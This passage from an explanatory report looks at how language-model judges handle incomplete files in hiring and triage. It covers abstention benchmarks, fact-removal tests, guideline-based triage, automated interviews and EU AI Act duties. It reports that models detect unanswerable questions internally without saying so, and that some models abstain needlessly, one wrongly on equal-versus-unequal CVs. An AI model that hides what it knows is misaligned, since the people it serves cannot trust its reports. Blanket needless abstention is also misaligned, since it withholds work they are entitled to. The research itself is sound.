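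Li and Gu also trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal activations whether a question was answerable. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the classifiers ranked them correctly about 96% of the time. Li and Gu then briefly trained the model on the phone question alone to behave as if it had the instruction. Its success on unanswerable questions rose to 86.1%, though it also abstained needlessly a few times. The classifiers did no better than before, so the training had apparently changed how the model responded to missing information rather than whether it detected it. When they restored the missing rate and repeated the training, the model showed no such gain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models detect internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to indicate this in their answers.

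A trained habit of answering could also explain why two studies of reasoning got different results. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, whereas reasoning greatly improved the results in *When to Stop Asking*. Every model in the second test had to pick one of two cases, so a reluctance to abstain could not hurt its results. Li and Gu suggest that the habit comes from training that mostly rewards final answers.

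But a missing instruction can't explain every failure. *When to Stop Asking* asked models directly which case had enough information, and even with reasoning on, four of the five chose wrongly in 10% to 20% of unchanged pairs. Li and Gu's results are consistent with this, because the missing premise in their questions always mattered and a model only had to notice that something was missing. With CHADS₂, a model also has to work out whether the missing fact could change the result.

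Some errors in *ClinDet-Bench* may have occurred simply because the prompts did not say whether to treat an unmentioned condition as absent. Doing so can be reasonable, since doctors' notes often leave out conditions that a patient does not have. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tested a related problem, in which a model must decide whether a source is complete enough for an omission to count as a "no". Explicit rules improved the accuracy of all three models. A prompt to abstain reduced unjustified "no" answers, but only by making the models answer "unknown" more often when "no" was correct.

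On this evidence, models detect gaps more often than they report them, and clear rules help more reliably than general instructions to be cautious. GPT-5.5 has come close to reliably identifying which gaps matter, but only in short cases with a fixed scoring rule. Nobody has shown that a model can do the same for a job application, where the employer may not have decided how much each fact counts.

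### How to separate the two explanations

An experiment could use the cases from *When to Stop Asking*, because the number of facts in them varies independently of whether those facts are enough to determine the verdict. Each model would judge every case, presented one at a time, under four prompts. The first would ask only for a verdict, and the second would add the option "Unable to determine". The third would also explain that unmentioned conditions are unknown. The fourth would also tell the model to calculate the lowest and highest possible totals before answering.

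If models can already tell that they have too little information and only need permission to say so, premature verdicts and needless abstentions should both become rare once the prompt offers that option. If the errors disappear only when the prompt explains how to treat unmentioned conditions, the cause was unclear criteria. If they disappear only when the prompt supplies the calculation, the models can apply the method but do not think of it themselves. Watanabe and colleagues report that worked examples of the procedure improve accuracy, which is some evidence for this last explanation. A model that still made many errors after all this help would lack the ability. Both kinds of error need to be counted, because a model that simply abstained more often would make fewer premature verdicts without being better at recognising when it has too little information.

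Li and Gu's classifiers could provide a second test for open models. If the classifiers could separate determinable cases from undeterminable ones that lack the same number of facts, the model would contain the relevant information even when its answer was wrong. Repeating every question several times would then show whether the wrong verdicts are random. A model that always treats unmentioned conditions as absent should repeat its mistakes, while the answers of a model that guesses each time should vary.

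## Using model judgements when files are incomplete

An employer can test how well a model judges incomplete files without first knowing why it misses the gaps. Other people's results are a poor substitute, because a model that judges well on one task may judge badly on another. When Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges on three benchmarks, some models' ranks differed by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another.

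### A test with facts removed

The test starts from complete files, so that the employer knows exactly what each later version lacks. For the warehouse job, the employer could use 40 past applications that all state three key facts: whether the applicant has a forklift licence, when each job began and ended, and how many staff the applicant supervised. Experienced managers rate each complete application, and their average rating remains the standard for every version of that file. The employer then prepares eight versions of each file, one for every combination of the three facts. The judge scores each version five times, in a new chat each time:

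40 files × 8 versions × 5 runs = 1,600 scores

One version is complete, three lack one fact, three lack two, and one lacks all three. For each version, the employer calculates the reliability, the retest standard deviation, the correlation with the managers' ratings and the average score. The employer can then plot reliability and correlation on one chart against the number of facts present. Testing every combination also shows which fact matters, whereas a count of missing facts would hide this.

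The employer should also try a second model and a second prompt wording on the complete files, which takes another 400 scores. The right remedy depends on the results.

| Result | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Models or wordings disagree on complete files | The criteria allow several standards | Write out the criteria |
| Without a fact, reruns vary more | The judge guesses the fact | Require the fact on the form, or ask for it |
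| Without a fact, correlation falls but reruns agree | The judge assumes the same value every time | Require or ask for the fact, and allow "cannot tell" |
| Without a fact, the average score shifts | The judge treats silence as good or bad news | State how to treat an unmentioned fact |
| Without a fact, nothing changes | The fact is redundant, or the judge ignores it | Drop the fact, or correct the criteria |

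Some cases will remain unclear after these remedies, and those should go to a person.

With 40 files and five runs, a gap of about 17% between two versions' retest standard deviations would be statistically significant. The correlations are less precise. A measured correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.77, although comparisons between versions are somewhat more precise because the same 40 people appear in each. An employer who can collect more scores should therefore add files rather than runs.

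The test also differs from real life because the employer deletes facts regardless of what they are, whereas applicants choose what to leave out. Most people with a forklift licence would mention it when applying for this job, so an application that doesn't list one is some evidence that the applicant has none. A judge that assumes this will score worse in the test than it would in practice. The employer could check how often the assumption is right by contacting 20 or 30 past applicants who listed no licence.

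### Written criteria in telephone triage

Nurses on medical helplines decide whether a caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or care at home. They follow published guidelines. Each guideline is a list of yes-or-no questions in order of urgency, and the first "yes" determines the recommendation. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) built a system in which GPT-5.2 chooses one of 314 guidelines and answers its questions from the nurse's written note. A fixed rule then turns the answers into a recommendation, so the model never decides the urgency itself.

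They ran this system and three simpler set-ups ten times each on the same 50 scenarios. The flip rate here is the share of scenarios whose urgency level varied across the ten runs.

| Set-up | Average accuracy | Flip rate | Right on all ten runs | Wrong on all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System that follows the guideline step by step | 96.6% | 6% | 47 | 0 |
| Model that reads the guideline and decides | 91.8% | 12% | 43 | 1 |
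| Model alone | 65.8% | 20% | 28 | 12 |
| Model with web search | 70.6% | 26% | 28 | 9 |

The guideline made verdicts steadier and more accurate. Most of the gain came from having the guideline at all. The difference between flip rates of 6% and 12% is only three scenarios and could be due to chance. Web search gave the model more text and made it slightly more accurate, but its verdicts were the least stable. The model alone was wrong on every run for 12 of the 50 scenarios, usually because it chose too urgent a level.

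These scenarios suited the system because their writers designed each one to test a particular guideline question and included enough detail to answer it. The system treats anything the note does not mention as a "no". On two older sets of cases from other researchers, its accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that those descriptions lacked enough detail and that a nurse would have needed to ask another question. More than half of the errors on the first set were missing recommendations, but most of those on the second were definite recommendations that were wrong. Good criteria therefore did not make up for missing evidence. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can answer "unknown" and then ask the caller a question or hand the case to a nurse.

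### Asking for what is missing

A required field on the application form is enough to establish a simple fact, such as whether the applicant has a licence. Qualities such as programming ability or autonomy take a conversation to establish. *Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) presents an automatic interviewer for assessing them. One model asks the applicant questions. A second model, the judge, uses a rubric that describes low, medium and high levels of each quality. It reads the CV, estimates the probability that the applicant is at each level, and updates these probabilities after every answer.

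One study tested its system on simulated applicants. It combined each of 30 real, anonymised CVs with six hidden ability profiles, and a language model played each of the resulting 180 applicants. The judge's estimates identified the right profile 16.7% of the time with the CV alone and 76.1% of the time after 12 questions and answers.

The starting figure is exactly one in six, the same as guessing, because every CV appeared with all six profiles and so gave no clue to which was correct. A real CV contains information about its owner's abilities, so an interview would probably add less. The simulated applicants also answered every question, whereas real ones may exaggerate or stop replying. The experiment shows that the system can extract information that an applicant has, but not how much hiring decisions would improve.

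Such estimates can be noisy. In a side experiment, Stuart and colleagues inserted an irrelevant answer into the interview and checked whether any probability moved by more than 4 percentage points. All the probabilities stayed within that limit only 2% of the time for a judge that reread all the evidence and started afresh, but 98% of the time for a judge that also saw its own previous estimates. There was little sign that seeing earlier estimates kept the second judge from correcting mistakes. When a later answer undermined earlier evidence, it lowered the relevant probability about as often as the first judge did.

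Probabilities can also show when a file lacks information. A score of 50 out of 100 could mean that an applicant is average or that the file contains no information. To test whether the judge's probabilities could distinguish these cases, Stuart and colleagues added a quality from an unrelated occupation to each rubric, such as a sales skill for a graphic designer. With no evidence, the judge should give each level a probability of about one third. The steadier judge came within 4 percentage points of this in 80% of tests. If the probabilities are nearly equal, an employer could ask for the missing information.

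The interviewer also needs the criteria. In a smaller test with 30 applicants, interviewers given the rubric changed the judge's estimates more than interviewers without it. Also giving them the judge's current estimates made little further difference.

### The limit of averaging

Rerunning a judge and averaging its scores is easier than contacting applicants. In the earlier model of merit, the judge that samples its guesses shows what this can achieve. If it sees n items of evidence and the employer averages R runs, then

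reliability = nR ÷ (nR + 4)

correlation with merit = √(w × reliability), where w = n ÷ (n + 4)

| Evidence and runs | Reliability | Correlation with merit | Typical distance from merit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 item, 1 run | 0.20 | 0.20 | 12.6 |
| 1 item, 16 runs | 0.80 | 0.40 | 9.2 |
| 4 items, 4 runs | 0.80 | 0.63 | 7.9 |
| 16 items, 1 run | 0.80 | 0.80 | 6.3 |

The formula gives the same reliability for sixteen runs on one item as for one run on sixteen items, so an employer who looked only at reliability could not tell the last three rows apart. Their correlations with merit differ because averaging runs removes the random part of the guess but adds no information about the applicant. With one item, no number of runs can raise the correlation above 0.45.

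Combining repeated runs helps when a judge's verdicts vary. Yagubyan found that, on average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. But those 50 runs come from the same model, so the vote recovers the model's usual answer whether or not it is correct. Extra runs help very little when a judge is consistent. In *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026), taking the median of several runs only slightly improved the scoring of students' music analyses.

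A panel of different models can cancel out biases that the models do not share. *CyclicJudge* (2026) therefore separates each judge's systematic bias from random noise when allocating judgements among judges, and Yang and colleagues count the independence of judges' errors as part of reliability. But every model on the panel reads the same CV, so if Ana's dates are missing, the models may all make the same assumption about them.

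### The form of the answer

The form of a judge's answer affects whether anyone notices a gap. Roy and colleagues compared six forms using 14 Indian job descriptions. For each job, they started with a CV that had exactly the required qualifications. They then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, which gave 210 CVs. Four open models judged each CV 20 times at temperature 0.

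Removing three qualifications from a CV or adding three changed scores from 0 to 100 most often, ratings from 1 to 5 less often, and choices between "shortlist" and "reject" least often. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original CV an average score of 72.0, compared with 59.5 without three required qualifications and 81.2 with three preferred ones added. It shortlisted all three versions every time, so an employer who asked only for a decision would have seen no difference between them.

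Scores have drawbacks too. For two of the four models, even the best cutoff for the model's scores reproduced its own shortlist with a balanced accuracy of only about 80%. A model's score and its decision are therefore separate judgements, and the employer should test whichever one it will use. A fine scale can also pick up noise that a yes-or-no answer would hide, so scores that change when facts are missing are not necessarily reliable.

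The fourth form was a checklist, in which the model labelled each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four models reliably detected added qualifications. They were much less consistent at detecting removed ones, with rates ranging from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MiniMax-M3 could therefore lower its score for a weaker CV without identifying what was missing.

The remaining two forms were comparisons, one between two CVs and the other among four. An employer who uses comparisons should show the model each set in several orders because of the order effects described earlier.

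A checklist with a "not stated" label is the most useful form for incomplete files, if the model passes a test of this kind. The checklist shows which fact is missing, and ordinary software can then check whether the case can be decided without it. In the earlier example, Ana scores about 78 with a licence and 58 without one. If the pass mark is 70, the employer needs to ask her whether she has one. If it is 50, she passes either way, so the employer can ask later.

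### Close calls

A missing fact matters most when candidates are nearly equal, and those cases are also the hardest for models. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman and colleagues gave nine models pairs of CVs in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications plus one, two or three more. The models could choose a candidate or abstain. The table shows, for five of the models, how often each chose the stronger candidate.

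| Model | One extra qualification | Two extra | Three extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5% | 82% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 71.5% | 82% |

Most errors were abstentions. For the median model, they made up 93% of errors, and picking the weaker candidate made up the other 7%. If that split also held for the closest pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 would have picked the weaker candidate in fewer than 1% of them. The exception was the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which picked the weaker candidate in about two thirds of its errors.

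When two software engineering CVs were equally qualified, the correct response was to abstain. Llama-3.3-70B did so on 96% of these pairs, but its results in the table suggest that it abstained often in general. Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 95% and still recognised most of the small differences in other pairs. GPT-4o-mini abstained on 72%, and Llama-3.1-8B on only 18%. The option to abstain is therefore much more useful with some models than with others. With real CVs from an online forum, the models chose the stronger candidate 9 percentage points less often on average and wrongly abstained more often.

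Some researchers argue that models should lean towards abstaining in important decisions, because extra human review does less harm than wrongly rejecting someone. That seems right for close calls between complete files. With incomplete files, abstaining is not enough, because the files may show a clear difference between candidates that does not exist. If Ana and another applicant are equally qualified but Ana forgot to list her licence, her CV shows one qualification fewer, and a model that reads both CVs correctly will prefer the other applicant.

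Companies that use several models can also choose which verdicts a person should check. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) rank the verdicts of a panel of models by risk of error without knowing the correct answers. The risk score rises when the panel only slightly favours one answer, when one model's verdict differs from what the others' responses predict, and when changing the answer order or rubric changes the verdict. On comparisons of chatbot answers, the panel's majority was wrong 34.3% of the time overall but 19.5% of the time in the lower-risk half. This implies an error rate of about 49% in the higher-risk half, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

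Sending the riskier half of the verdicts to people would catch most of the errors, but one in five of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong. Ba and colleagues did not test files with missing facts. If every judge fills a gap in the same way, they will agree and the verdict could look safe, so an employer should flag missing key facts separately from disagreement.

### Who bears the cost of incomplete files

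Incomplete files are more common in some groups than in others. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) reports that US credit scores predict default less precisely for groups that lenders have traditionally under-served. The main reason is that their credit files contain less information, so a better prediction method would not solve the problem. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone cut the gap in loan approvals by about half.

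The model of merit shows how this happens even if a judge applies the same rule to every file. Suppose the pass mark is 70, ten points above the pool's average. A strong applicant has a merit of 80 and a weak one has 50, and each has only one item of evidence on file. The employer could handle their files in four ways.

| Treatment of a file with one item | Strong applicant passes | Weak applicant passes |
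|---|---|---|
| Reject it as incomplete | 0% | 0% |
| Use the judge's best estimate | 7% | 0.1% |
| Let the judge sample a guess | 27% | 11% |
| Ask for more until there are 16 items, then use the best estimate | 93% | Almost 0% |

If 40% of one group and 10% of another have one-item files, and everyone else has sixteen-item files, the best-estimate judge passes 59% of strong applicants in the first group and 85% in the second, even though it is not told which group anyone belongs to.

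The effect reverses when the standard is low. With a pass mark of 50, an applicant with a merit of 40 passes 93% of the time with one item on file and 7% with sixteen, because an estimate based on little information stays close to the average. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) argues that when lending standards are selective, gathering more information can raise the chance that creditworthy people from groups with lower average scores get loans, without making predictions less accurate for anyone else.

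Missing qualifications might also give irrelevant details more influence. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of surnames linked to India's disadvantaged castes, but they report individual cases in which scores diverged. GPT-OSS-120B scored "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" at 85 each on the same complete CV for an IT job. With two qualifications removed, it gave them 55 and 78. In another example, the name from the disadvantaged group scored higher. Roy and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the results, so the differences may reflect noise rather than caste bias. Either explanation would be a reason to treat scores based on incomplete CVs with caution.

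Rejecting all incomplete files takes little work and is consistent, but it puts the whole burden on the applicants. It is easiest to defend when the form clearly asked for a fact that anyone could supply. Guessing gives strong applicants with sparse files some chance, but it also passes weak applicants and treats equal ones differently by luck. Guessing may be acceptable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as when the next stage is a short phone call.

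Deferring gives the best decisions in the table, but it takes staff time. If 300 of 1,000 applicants have incomplete files and following up each file takes ten minutes, the employer needs 50 hours. It can reduce this by first deciding every case where the missing facts could not change the outcome. It should also hold the post open until replies arrive, so that the delay does not disadvantage people with incomplete files.

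### Duties on input data in the European Union

European law will soon require employers to do some of this. The EU's AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Employment* page classifies software that ranks CVs against a job description as high-risk, even if recruiters can override the ranking. It also includes software that scores applicants' answers to decide who gets an interview, so an automatic interviewer would probably qualify too. Software that only organises information from CVs into a searchable database is exempt from the high-risk rules.

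The Act calls an organisation that uses such a system a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must ensure that the input data they control is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. They must also assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is being used on them.

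The duty on input data does not expressly require every file to be complete. An employer controls its job description and application form, but not what applicants choose to write. On a natural reading, the duty would cover a form with no field for a fact the system relies on, but perhaps not a field that an applicant leaves blank. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 26, which may settle the question.

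These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that buys a CV-ranking system before December 2027 and never changes it significantly may therefore never have to meet the input-data duty.

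The European Union's amendment also lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Strict safeguards apply, and these checks are optional. If other data were not enough, an employer could use this provision to find out whether incomplete files are more common in some groups and whether its judge rejects strong applicants from those groups more often.
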